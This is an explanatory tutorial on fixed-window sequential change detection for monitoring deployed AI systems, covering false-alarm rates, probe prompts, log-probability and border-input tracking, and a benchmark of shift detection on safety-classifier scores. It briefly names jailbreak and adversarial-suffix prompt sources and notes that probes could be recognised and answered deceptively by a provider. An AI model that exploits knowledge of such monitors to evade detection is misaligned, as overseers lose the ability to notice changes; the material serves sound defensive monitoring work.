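# Detecting abrupt shifts in a deployed AI system's inputs or outputs with fixed-window sequential monitoring

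## What sequential change detection is and what a false-alarm interval means

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with deciding, as data arrive one item at a time, whether the process behind them has changed. Factories use it to notice that a machine has slipped out of adjustment, and health agencies use it to notice outbreaks. Operators of deployed AI systems face the same kind of problem. A system's requests and outputs can shift when the developer ships an update, a new group of users arrives, or a search tool that the system depends on breaks. The operator wants to learn of the change soon, without frequent false alarms.

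Suppose an assistant refuses 2% of requests until an update raises the rate to 5%. Outsiders can detect the change only from the assistant's behaviour, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that people usually report such behaviour without the error analysis needed to separate a real change from noise. In 500 requests at the old rate, the assistant refuses 10 on average, but by chance it refuses 16 or more about 4.7% of the time. An analyst who tests one batch of 500 and treats 16 or more refusals as a sign of change therefore has a roughly 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate hasn't changed. At the new rate, the batch would contain about 25 refusals on average, and the test would almost always detect the change.

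A monitor repeats this test at every request, each time counting the refusals among the latest 500. A stream of 10,000 requests contains 20 non-overlapping batches of 500. If nothing has changed, each batch has a 4.7% chance of reaching 16 refusals, so the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.953^{20}$, or about 62%. The monitor also checks the overlapping batches, so the actual chance is higher.

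Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, measured the same inflation when searching finished records for a change, using simulated records of 120 observations. The thresholds gave false positives in 4.2% to 5.7% of records when applied at one moment chosen beforehand. Applying them at all 73 candidate moments raised the rate to between 30% and 51%. Setting each threshold against the largest value found anywhere in the search brought the rate back to between 4.1% and 6.1%. A live stream has no last moment, so there is no complete search to set the threshold against, and monitoring requires another way of counting false alarms.

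### The terms

The *stream* is the sequence of measurements the operator takes from requests or outputs, in order of arrival. In the example, each measurement is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The *baseline distribution* is the distribution of the measurements when nothing has changed, which in the example is a 2% chance of a 1. Operators rarely know it exactly, so they estimate it from a *reference sample* of measurements recorded during a period they judge normal. The *change point* is when the distribution changes, and an *abrupt shift* is a change that happens all at once or nearly so.

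The *fixed window* is the latest $L$ measurements, with $L$ constant (500 above). The monitor computes a *window statistic*, which measures how far the window is from the baseline distribution, and raises an alarm when the statistic passes the *threshold*. Two quantities describe how well the monitor works. The *average run length*, or ARL, is the expected number of measurements until a false alarm when nothing has changed. The *detection delay* is the number of measurements between a real change and the alarm.

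### From Shewhart's chart to two phases

The first monitor of this kind tracked a defect rate, which is much like a refusal rate. On May 16, 1924, Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories issued a memorandum with a sketch of what engineers now call a control chart, according to *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?*, a page in the handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. Hunter reproduces the memo's text in *The First Control Chart*. Shewhart wanted a report that would show at a glance whether variations in the percentage of defective apparatus were significant. The usual chart plots such a statistic over time between two limits, three standard errors above and below its mean.

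If points are independent and normally distributed, a stable process lands outside three-standard-deviation limits with probability 0.0027. The average run length (ARL), or average number of points until a false alarm, is therefore about 370, which became a conventional figure. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, report that most research still evaluates charts at an ARL of 200 or 370. They advise practitioners to choose the ARL from the costs of false and missed alarms instead. That advice is hard to avoid for AI traffic, because at 1,000 requests a minute, with a check at every request, an ARL of 370 means a false alarm about every 22 seconds on average. Reducing that to one a month would take an ARL of about 43 million.

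Shewhart's chart is used to test each point by itself. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed accumulating evidence over successive points, a method now called CUSUM, and used the average run length to measure the risk of false alarms. Practitioners later split the work into two phases. Zwetsloot and colleagues tentatively trace the phases' names to a 1976 paper. In Phase I, people study recorded data, look for outliers, discard data with a known cause that can be eliminated, and decide what counts as normal. In Phase II, they use the chart to compare new data with that baseline. Zwetsloot and colleagues think that research papers neglect Phase I, although most of the learning about a process happens there.

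### The formal problem

Let the measurements $X_1, X_2, \dots$ follow a distribution $F_0$ up to time $\nu$ and another distribution $F_1$ afterwards. Nobody knows $\nu$, and if no change ever comes it is infinite. Write $W_t$ for the window statistic at time $t$ and $b$ for the threshold. The alarm time is

$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge L : W_t > b\}.$$

Mathematicians call $\tau$ a stopping time, which means that the decision to raise the alarm at time $t$ may use the measurements up to $t$ and none that come later. With $\mathbb{E}_\infty$ for the expectation when no change occurs and $\mathbb{E}_\nu$ for the expectation when one occurs at $\nu$, the two quantities from above become

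$$\text{ARL} = \mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau], \qquad \text{expected delay} = \mathbb{E}_\nu[\tau - \nu \mid \tau > \nu].$$

The condition $\tau > \nu$ excludes runs in which the monitor had already raised a false alarm. A monitor that never raises an alarm has an infinite ARL but never detects a change, so the task is to keep the delay short while holding the ARL at or above a chosen value $\gamma$. Raising the threshold lengthens both the ARL and the delay.

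The delay also depends on when the change comes and on what the stream held before it. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (Noonan, 2021) describes the two usual criteria that account for this. Pollak's criterion takes the largest expected delay over all possible change points. Lorden's also assumes the least favourable data before the change. Earlier data matter with a fixed window because, right after the update, the window of 500 still consists almost entirely of old requests. Its expected number of refusals is $10 + 0.03n$ after $n$ new requests, so it reaches 16 only after 200 of them, and a window that started with 6 refusals instead of 10 would need longer.

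### Shifts in inputs, in outputs, and in outputs given inputs

A rise in refusals from 2% to 5% does not by itself show that the assistant has changed. Suppose that 10% of requests touch on sensitive subjects, that the assistant refuses a fifth of those, and that it answers everything else. That gives 2%. If sensitive requests grow to 25% of traffic, the rate becomes 5% with the same assistant. If the traffic stays the same and an update makes the assistant refuse half of the sensitive requests, the rate is again 5%. In symbols, for a request $x$ and an outcome $y$,

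$$P(y) = \sum_x P(y \mid x)\,P(x).$$

A shift in inputs changes $P(x)$, a shift in outputs changes $P(y)$, and a shift in outputs given inputs changes $P(y \mid x)$. A monitor on the refusal rate tracks only $P(y)$, so it cannot distinguish a change in the traffic from a change in the assistant. It also misses both changes if their effects on the refusal rate cancel.

Holding the requests constant isolates the third kind. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, does this for two successive versions of a system with the statistic

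$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[g_t(x) \ne g_{t+1}(x)],$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering, abstaining or escalating, and $\mathcal{D}$ is in practice a fixed set of test requests. Two versions that each refuse 2% of requests, but entirely different ones, have the same refusal rate and a $D$ of 4%. A nonzero value need not mean harm, since an update may change outcomes for the better. The statistic also misses any change in what an answer contains as long as the system still answers.

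### Average run length and the chance of a false alarm

Unlike an ordinary test, a monitor has no single false-positive probability that holds for all time, because a false alarm becomes more likely the longer the stream runs before the change. *Diffusion-Based Hypothesis Testing and Change-Point Detection* (2025) gives this as the reason for using the mean time to a false alarm, since under any non-trivial rule the probability of an alarm before the change approaches one as the change comes later.

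People easily misread that mean as a quiet period. Suppose that each look at the stream raises a false alarm with probability $p$, independently of the other looks. The waiting time then has a geometric distribution, with mean $1/p$ and

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\tau \le n) = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

An ARL of 1,000 means $p = 0.001$, and the probability of a false alarm within the first 1,000 measurements is $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$. Half of such monitors raise a false alarm by measurement 693. About 5% raise one within the first 50 measurements, and another 5% run past 3,000 without one, which pulls the mean up. An operator who wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in 1,000 measurements needs an ARL of about 19,500.

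Successive fixed windows share all but one of their measurements, so the tests are not independent and the geometric formula is only an approximation. The approximation is usually good when the ARL is many times the window length $L$, because windows more than $L$ apart share no data. Pollak and Tartakovsky proved in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* that, for a class of detectors that includes CUSUM, the time to a false alarm approaches an exponential distribution, the continuous counterpart of the geometric, as the ARL grows. An exponential distribution is determined by its mean, so when this approximation holds, the ARL is enough to calculate the probability of a false alarm within any given period.

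Without such a result, we can infer much less from the ARL. A monitor that goes off at the first measurement half the time, and otherwise at measurement 1,999, also has an ARL of 1,000. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore also requires that the chance of a false alarm by any fixed time $m$ be at most $m/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1{,}000$, the chance of a false alarm in the first 50 measurements can be at most 5%, which is almost exactly the chance under the geometric distribution.

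A much stricter alternative is to bound the probability of ever raising a false alarm. A monitor with independent looks and an ARL of 1,000 is certain to raise one eventually, and keeping the lifetime probability below one requires an infinite ARL, as Song notes. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, study the case where neither $F_0$ nor $F_1$ is known in advance. A stream that has followed $F_1$ from the start then counts as normal, so under such a bound the monitor must have a positive chance of staying silent on it forever. That chance stays positive when finitely many measurements from $F_0$ come first (under a mild condition on the two distributions), which makes the expected delay infinite. The ARL is the more usable target for a service that runs without an end date and whose staff can look into an occasional false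 alarm.

### Independent data and a known baseline

Textbook ARL figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that the measurements are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) until the change, meaning that no measurement influences another and all come from the same distribution. The second is that this baseline distribution is known. Noonan observes that most classical results also depend on the distribution after the change being fully known.

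The 4.7% in the refusal example relied on both assumptions. If the true normal rate is 2.2% instead of 2%, the chance that a single window reaches 16 refusals roughly doubles, to about 9%. An error of that size is easy to make, since an estimate from 5,000 reference requests has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. The error also persists, because every later look uses the same baseline. *Profile monitoring of random functions with Gaussian process basis expansions* (2025) proves that when the threshold is one of the ranked values in the reference sample, run lengths are not geometric, even for independent data, and become so only as the sample grows. If the threshold is the most extreme of $m$ reference values, the chance of a false alarm within the next $m$ measurements is, by symmetry, exactly one half. Yet the ARL is infinite, because a few reference samples give thresholds so extreme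 that a false alarm takes enormously long. Zwetsloot and colleagues state that matching the performance that theory gives for a known baseline generally requires impractically large reference samples.

Independence is the harder assumption to defend for a language model in use, because a user who gets a refusal often rephrases the request and gets another refusal. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, a position paper written for a discussion in *The American Statistician*, Xie (2026) argues that statisticians should treat the whole deployment as a dependent, adaptive process. Xie's unit is the interaction $X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t)$, which consists of a prompt with its context, the model's response, and any feedback from the user, a tool or the environment. Both the prompt and the response may depend on everything that came before. The operator computes a score from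 each interaction for the property of interest, such as reliability or safety, and applies an alarm rule of the form given above to the sequence of scores.

In the simplest version, the scores follow $F_0$ before the change and $F_1$ after it. Xie considers another version more relevant to language models, in which the distribution of the next score *given the past* changes and the scores may keep shifting afterward. The change may come from the prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback or the refusal policy. The refusal monitor would then compare each outcome with the normal chance of a refusal at that point in that conversation, which is much higher than 2% for a third rephrasing of a refused request. Xie's paper contains no experiment and no method for setting $b$ under these conditions, so it supports this way of modeling the change more than it supports any particular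 monitor. Xie also concludes that if the system has entered a new regime, the operator may have to suspend the old guarantees after an alarm and rebuild them from new data.

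## Choosing which requests and which measurements to watch

The operator of a monitor has to decide which stream of numbers it tracks. Xie suggests several for language models, including calibration scores, corrections by human users, consistency with retrieved documents, and error rates within particular groups. None of these suits every purpose. The operator first has to choose where to measure, and then what to measure there.

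### Live traffic and probe prompts

Live inputs show what users send, regardless of what the system does with it. Live outputs show what users get, but a shift in them can come from the users or from the system, as it could for the refusal rate that rose from 2% to 5%. *Probe prompts* are test inputs that the operator sends to the system at regular intervals. Because these inputs never change, a shift in the answers must come from the system, which includes the model, its hidden instructions and the servers that run it. However, probes don't show what users send, and they test only the behavior they elicit.

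Customers of a model provider often have to rely mostly on probes because they can't see the provider's other traffic. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites earlier work showing that commercial models can change substantially, often without explicit notice.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made the best-known early comparison of this kind in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 100 sensitive questions, GPT-4's rate of direct answers fell from 21% to 5%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 2% to 8%. GPT-4's responses to these questions also shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it stopped explaining its refusals.

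The study also shows how much the result can depend on the measurement. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started adding formatting marks that prevented its code from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70%. A monitor would therefore have recorded a sharp drop or an improvement, depending on whether it tested the raw output or the cleaned code. Both results would have been correct, since a customer whose software ran the raw output did have a broken product.

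Answers vary even when the questions are fixed. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, but two runs of the same version also disagreed, on 2.8% of questions in March and 7.0% in June. The monitor therefore needs a baseline distribution for the probe answers too. Chen and colleagues didn't need an alarm rule because they compared two versions with known dates. Running such tests continually is also expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

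### Tracking log probabilities

Their own method cuts the cost by requesting almost no text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one. Some providers' programming interfaces (APIs) return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually 5 to 20 of them. These numbers contain much more information than the single token the model drew.

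The probe is the single letter "x", with one token of output. It isn't tailored to any particular change. It works because fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and similar modifications usually alter all of a model's weights, so they tend to affect its answer to any prompt at least slightly. Longer prompts, up to 33 tokens, did only about one percentage point better.

The log probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because servers process requests in batches with other people's requests and send them to different machines. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages. They collect $N$ responses from each of two periods and list every token that appears in any of them. Where a response omits a token, they fill in that response's lowest reported value. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods,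 and there are $n$ tokens, the statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

To judge whether $S$ is large, they pool the $2N$ responses, split them at random into two groups of $N$, and compute $S$ again. They repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an $S$ at least as large as the real split does. If nothing has changed, the real split is like any other random split, so a very small share is evidence of a change. This permutation test works without a known distribution, but it assumes that responses from the two periods are interchangeable when nothing has changed. A daily cycle in server load could break that assumption.

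Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). They altered the models by fine-tuning, deleting weights and adding random noise, with changes ranging from tiny to drastic. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a comparison involving a real change gets a higher score than one without a change. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915 and cost $0.14 a year for hourly checks. A detector based on 100 algebra questions reached 0.878 for $332 a year, and one that compares longer passages of text reached 0.670 for $146. The confidence intervals of the first two overlap considerably (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so the evidence that log-probability tracking costs less is much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate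 overall.

They then monitored 189 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. Each hour, they computed $S$ between two adjacent windows of 24 responses. They flagged a change when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Using fixed windows delays detection. If an update moves the log probabilities by 2 on average, $S$ takes about 12 hours to reach 1.0, because only half of the responses in the newer window then come from after the update.

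The rule flagged 37 changes on 29 endpoints. 34 of the changes were on open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two said they couldn't share details and two did not reply. The 12-standard-deviation rule has no stated average run length (ARL), so the number of false alarms among the 37 is unknown.

The main limitation is access to log probabilities, which only 23% of the responding endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned. Monitoring a single output token also misses changes that appear only later in an answer, such as a stronger tendency to stop early. The method doesn't distinguish a new model from new server software.

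### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking, which needs only the text that the model returns. The method uses *border inputs*, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie, or nearly tie, as the most likely first token of the answer.

The reason for their sensitivity lies in how a model chooses tokens. The model gives each token a score $z$, and a setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how strongly it favors high scores. If only two tokens matter, the probability of the first is

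$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)/T}}.$$

Suppose the two tokens tie, so $p$ is one half, and an update raises the first token's score by 0.03. At a temperature of 1, $p$ rises to 0.507, and it would take well over 10,000 samples to distinguish that from one half. At a temperature of 0.01, $p$ rises to 0.95, which a handful of samples can reveal. But if the first token had already been ahead by 1, the model would return it practically every time at the low temperature, before and after the update, so the output would not reveal the change.

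The general result concerns a signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how far a small change in the model moves the output distribution relative to the randomness of sampling. With two tokens, the square of this ratio is proportional to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}.$$

If the top two tokens are tied, $p(1-p)$ stays at one quarter as the temperature falls, so the ratio grows without limit. If one token leads, $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially, much faster than $1/T^2$ grows, so the ratio goes to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for any number of tokens and almost every direction in which the weights might change.

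Exact ties should almost never occur among real numbers. They turn out to be common in practice, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to rounding and to the fluctuations between identical requests. That makes the procedure simple:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that produce more than one distinct first token.
2. Sample five of these border inputs 50 times each, as the reference sample.
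3. At each later check, sample each of the five three times, and compare the frequencies of the tokens with those in the reference sample.

The comparison uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of frequencies, averaged over the five prompts. Several prompts are necessary because three samples give little evidence about any one of them. An unchanged prompt with a 50–50 tie returns three identical tokens with probability one quarter. If the monitor raised an alarm only when all five prompts returned three identical tokens, the probability of a false alarm would be $(1/4)^5$, or 1 in 1,024 per check, which is about one every 43 days with hourly checks. But if the ties were really 80–20, each prompt would return three identical tokens 52% of the time, and the same rule would give a false alarm about every 26 hours. The 50 reference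 samples let the operator measure the real split instead of assuming an even one.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on altered versions of nine models. It reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks, and 0.87 on models fine-tuned for just one step. The best competing method that uses only text reached 0.61 at a similar cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88, hence the claimed 30-fold saving. Log-probability tracking is still cheaper and somewhat more accurate where it's available, but border inputs work on many more endpoints. The search, using 2,000 candidate prompts and no extra reasoning tokens, found at least one border input on 76% of 131 commercial endpoints.

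In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. This is better confirmation than the log-probability study had. But they counted a change only if the distance stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four, so a live monitor using this rule would report changes at least four days late.

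Such sensitivity isn't always desirable, since a customer may only want to know whether a reseller has substituted a cheaper model. To test for this, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, because models differ in which options they favor. With five such probes and 250 requests, at a cost of $0.003 to $0.048 per audit, they detected most substitutions among 16 models. Changed settings sometimes triggered the test even when the model was the same. The test is also designed to be run once, with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. If it were run every hour at that rate, it would give a false alarm about every 20 hours.

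### What probes miss

Probes test only the route through which they are sent. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API. Probes sent to the API would have shown nothing unusual. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that each change also affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. Even probes sent through Claude Code would therefore have detected a change only if they used the affected features.

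Partial faults are also hard to detect because they change average measurements less. Server bugs in 2025 affected at most 16% of requests to one Claude model, yet went undetected for weeks. If a fault affects 16% of requests at random, it alters only about one probe in six and moves the average log probability by only 16% as much as it would if it affected every request. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes a passage explaining that Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had met the bugs. Automatic measurements on live outputs could help when access is limited, because a monitor can keep one number per conversation without anyone reading the text.

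A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognize probes and answer them with the old model. Live outputs are harder to fake because they are the service itself. If an operator monitors both, and live outputs shift while probe outputs stay steady, then either the users or some part of the system that the probes don't reach has probably changed. A monitor on live inputs can help show which.

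### One number or many

On live traffic, the simplest measurements reduce each request or response to one number, such as the 1 or 0 for a refusal. Output length takes almost no computation, and it can change in response to problems that nobody thought to define. When GPT-4 stopped reasoning step by step about prime numbers in 2023, its average answer to those questions fell from 638 characters to 4. But length doesn't measure whether an answer is right. A *safety classifier* is a model that estimates the probability that a text is harmful, and a *judge* is a language model that grades responses against written criteria. Both come closer to measuring what the operator cares about, but their scores also depend on the model doing the scoring. If the judge runs on a commercial API and its provider updates it, the scores can shift while the monitored system stays the same.

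An *embedding* is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers that a model computes from a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings retain more information about the text than the refusal rate or average length, so a monitor on them can detect a change of topic, style or language even when those two measurements stay the same.

That breadth reduces sensitivity to any one change. Suppose, for simplicity, that an embedding has 768 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at baseline, and that a shift moves one of them by 0.5. With a window of 100, the average of that coordinate has a standard error of 0.1, so a narrow monitor that tracks only this average would register a move of 5 standard errors. A broad monitor might add up the squares of all 768 standardized averages. The shift raises this sum by 25, which is too little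 to distinguish from normal variation because the sum's standard deviation at baseline is $\sqrt{2 \times 768}$, or about 39. The broad monitor would need about 784 shifted measurements for the sum to rise by 5 standard deviations. If the shift instead moves every coordinate by 0.5, the sum for a window of 100 rises by 19,200, or about 490 standard deviations, while the narrow monitor's average still moves by only 5 standard errors. A narrow monitor on the wrong coordinate would never detect the first shift.

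*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in real text. Its main monitors learn what to measure while they run, using either embeddings or yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model. In one test, the researchers raised the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88%. Among the monitors without advance knowledge of the shift, the one that used questions detected it fastest, and it arrived at questions such as whether the review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere.

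The order reversed when Zhou and colleagues studied an AI scribe in a hospital. They examined the clinical notes it drafted, together with the doctors' edits, from the 60 days before and after a known model update that changed the notes' overall structure and made them more concise. The monitor on embeddings detected the change sooner than the one on questions, although the staff found the questions more useful for deciding what to do. At the same target ARL, a combination of the two ranked first or second in every experiment on text.

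Knowing the shift in advance doesn't guarantee a good measurement. Zhou and colleagues also gave a fixed monitor the right topic for the restaurant reviews, ambiance, using sample texts about it to define a direction in embedding space. The monitor was still slow to detect the shift, apparently because the sample texts represented the change poorly. An operator who expects a particular shift would benefit from first testing the measurement on examples of it.

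### A benchmark on safety-classifier scores

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) contains the most detailed test of a fixed window on a single number. The monitor tracks the scores that a safety classifier gives to incoming prompts. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen reference sample using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Leong set the thresholds by simulating streams without a shift.

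Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source. There were five sources:

- harmful prompts that a language model had paraphrased
- prompts that mixed languages
- long texts with harmful passages embedded in them
- jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) from public collections
- harmful prompts with an optimized string of tokens at the end, meant to fool a classifier

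Leong combined these with four classifiers, two window lengths and 20 random seeds, giving 800 cells. A cell counted as a success only if the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream with no change.

By this standard the monitor succeeded in 694 cells, or 86.8%. It eventually raised an alarm on every shifted stream, and all 106 failures were false alarms. In 68 cells the alarm came before the change, in 45 the monitor raised one on the unchanged stream, and seven of these cells had both problems. Among the successes, the mean delay with a window of 100 was 39.7 prompts, at which point about 40% of the window came from the new source. With a window of 200, the mean delay was 45.6 prompts.

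The delays varied widely. These are the means over both window lengths, in prompts:

| New source | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Mixed languages | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Optimized endings | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

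DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small classifiers with 86 million parameters each, while the other two are language models about a hundred times larger. Paraphrases showed up slowly in the large models' scores but quickly in DeBERTa's, and optimized endings showed the opposite pattern, so the delay measured on one classifier doesn't reliably predict the delay on another. Leong tested whether the spread of each classifier's scores on normal prompts explained these differences. Wider spread went with longer delay across the four classifiers, with a correlation of 0.97, but the correlation was only 0.21 among six variants of the small type, and the cause remains unknown.

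The false alarm rate is less reassuring as an ARL. The monitor raised a false alarm on 5.6% of the unchanged streams, which were 500 prompts long. It couldn't raise one until two window lengths had passed, so false alarms were possible on only 300 prompts per stream with the shorter window and 100 with the longer. If false alarms arrive at a constant rate, the ARL is roughly 3,500 prompts, or three to four minutes of traffic at 1,000 prompts a minute. A busy service would need a much higher threshold, which would make detection delays longer than those in the table.

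The shifts were also easier to detect than many real ones. Almost all the traffic changed at once from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which is the difference a safety classifier is trained to measure. When Leong simulated a constant share of shifted prompts mixed with normal ones, the monitor with a window of 100 detected the shift in at least 80% of streams only when shifted prompts made up 20% of the traffic. At that share, detection took 365 prompts on average.

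Some of the sources also contained accidental clues to the shift. The model that wrote the paraphrases refused in about 14% to 20% of the examples that Leong checked, so its refusals ended up in the stream as if they were prompts. In the long texts, the test software kept only the first 1,000 characters, which removed the whole harmful passage from 200 of the 300 examples. The monitor still detected that shift quickly, because the harmless text around the passages differed enough from the earlier prompts to move the scores. An alarm from such a monitor is evidence that the distribution of scores has changed, but it doesn't establish that users have become more dangerous or that the classifier has become less accurate.

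In a smaller trial, Leong also monitored the classifiers' internal embeddings and detected the shift in all 120 shifted streams. The delay was always exactly 100 prompts because the test examined only windows of shifted prompts that began at the change. The figures therefore don't show whether monitoring embeddings or scores would have raised an alarm earlier.

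## Computing the window statistic

Suppose an assistant receives 600 requests a minute and normally refuses 2% of them. The operator records the share of requests refused each minute instead of a 1 or 0 for each request, so window lengths and ARLs are in minutes.

A normal minute contains 12 refusals on average. If the requests are independent, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{600 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}$, or about 3.43 refusals, which is 0.57 percentage points when expressed as a refusal rate. Averaging ten independent minutes divides this by $\sqrt{10}$, giving about 0.18 percentage points. A refusal rate of 2.5% is therefore less than one standard deviation above normal for a single minute, but almost three for a ten-minute average.

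### The moving sum

The simplest window statistic adds up the latest $L$ measurements and standardises the total. If the measurements have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ at baseline, it is

$$Z_t = \frac{S_t - L\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{L}}, \qquad S_t = \sum_{i=t-L+1}^{t} X_i.$$

When nothing has changed, $Z_t$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Standardising the moving average instead of the sum gives the same number.

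Suppose $L = 10$ and the last ten minutes had 14, 9, 12, 17, 13, 15, 18, 11, 16 and 19 refusals. The total is 144, against a normal 120, and the standard deviation of a ten-minute total is $3.43\sqrt{10}$, or 10.84, so $Z_t = 24/10.84 \approx 2.2$. Rates give the same result, since the average of 2.4% is 0.4 percentage points above normal and $0.4/0.18 \approx 2.2$. When the refusal rate is normal, $|Z_t|$ is at least this large about 3% of the time.

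The moving sum detects changes in the mean. If the mean moves by $\delta$, the expected value of $Z_t$ in a full window moves by $\delta\sqrt{L}/\sigma$. An operator who also cares about falls in the refusal rate can use the absolute value of $Z_t$. Noonan gives a theoretical reason to use this statistic by deriving it from the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the data are with a change than without one) for a temporary change of known length $L$. For a rise in the mean of normally distributed data, the operator can use the same moving sum whatever the size of the rise.

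A change that leaves the mean the same has no systematic effect on $Z_t$. For example, if a fault makes the assistant alternate between refusing no requests one minute and 24 the next, any ten minutes contain 120 refusals and $Z_t$ is exactly zero. A different statistic computed from the same per-minute rates could detect this fault, but some changes become undetectable when the operator records only a rate. Song proves that if the recorded quantity has the same distribution before and after a change, no test based on that quantity detects the change more often than it gives false alarms.

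Updating the sum takes one addition for the new measurement and one subtraction for the oldest. The monitor has to store the latest $L$ measurements so that the oldest is available to subtract.

### Overlapping and disjoint windows

If the next minute has 13 refusals, they replace the 14 from the oldest minute, so the total falls to 143 and $Z_t$ falls from 2.21 to 2.12. Neighbouring windows nearly always give similar values because they share nine of their ten measurements.

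More generally, two windows that end $k$ minutes apart share $L - k$ measurements. With independent measurements, the covariance of their sums is $(L-k)\sigma^2$ and each sum has variance $L\sigma^2$, so the correlation is

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{k}{L}\right).$$

In the ten-minute example, neighbouring window statistics have a correlation of 0.9 and typically differ by $\sqrt{2/L}$, or about 0.45. With a window of 500 single requests, the correlation is 0.998 and the typical difference is 0.06.

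High values therefore come in runs. Under the normal approximation, if $Z_t$ exceeds 3 by chance in one ten-minute window, it also exceeds 3 in the next window about 45% of the time, compared with 0.13% for a window that shares no data with the first. An operator who sees $Z_t$ above 3 for four minutes in a row therefore has much less evidence than four independent windows would provide.

Disjoint windows avoid this. The operator computes a value at minute 10, another at minute 20, and so on, and these values are independent if the data are. But a change may be split between two windows. Suppose the refusal rate rises to 2.6% for exactly ten minutes. A window that covers those ten minutes has an expected $Z_t$ of 3.3. If the rise is split evenly between two disjoint windows, each has an expected value of only 1.7. With overlapping windows, one window always covers exactly those ten minutes.

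Overlapping windows also give chance more opportunities, though fewer than the number of values suggests: an hour has 60 values but only six windows' worth of separate data. Ray Choudhury and Xie (2026), in *High-Dimensional Robust Change-Point Detection via Angular Kernel Statistics*, put limits on the effect. If a single normal window passes the threshold with probability $q$, their result is

$$\frac{1}{4q} - \frac{1}{2} \ \le\ \text{ARL}\ \le\ \frac{L}{q}.$$

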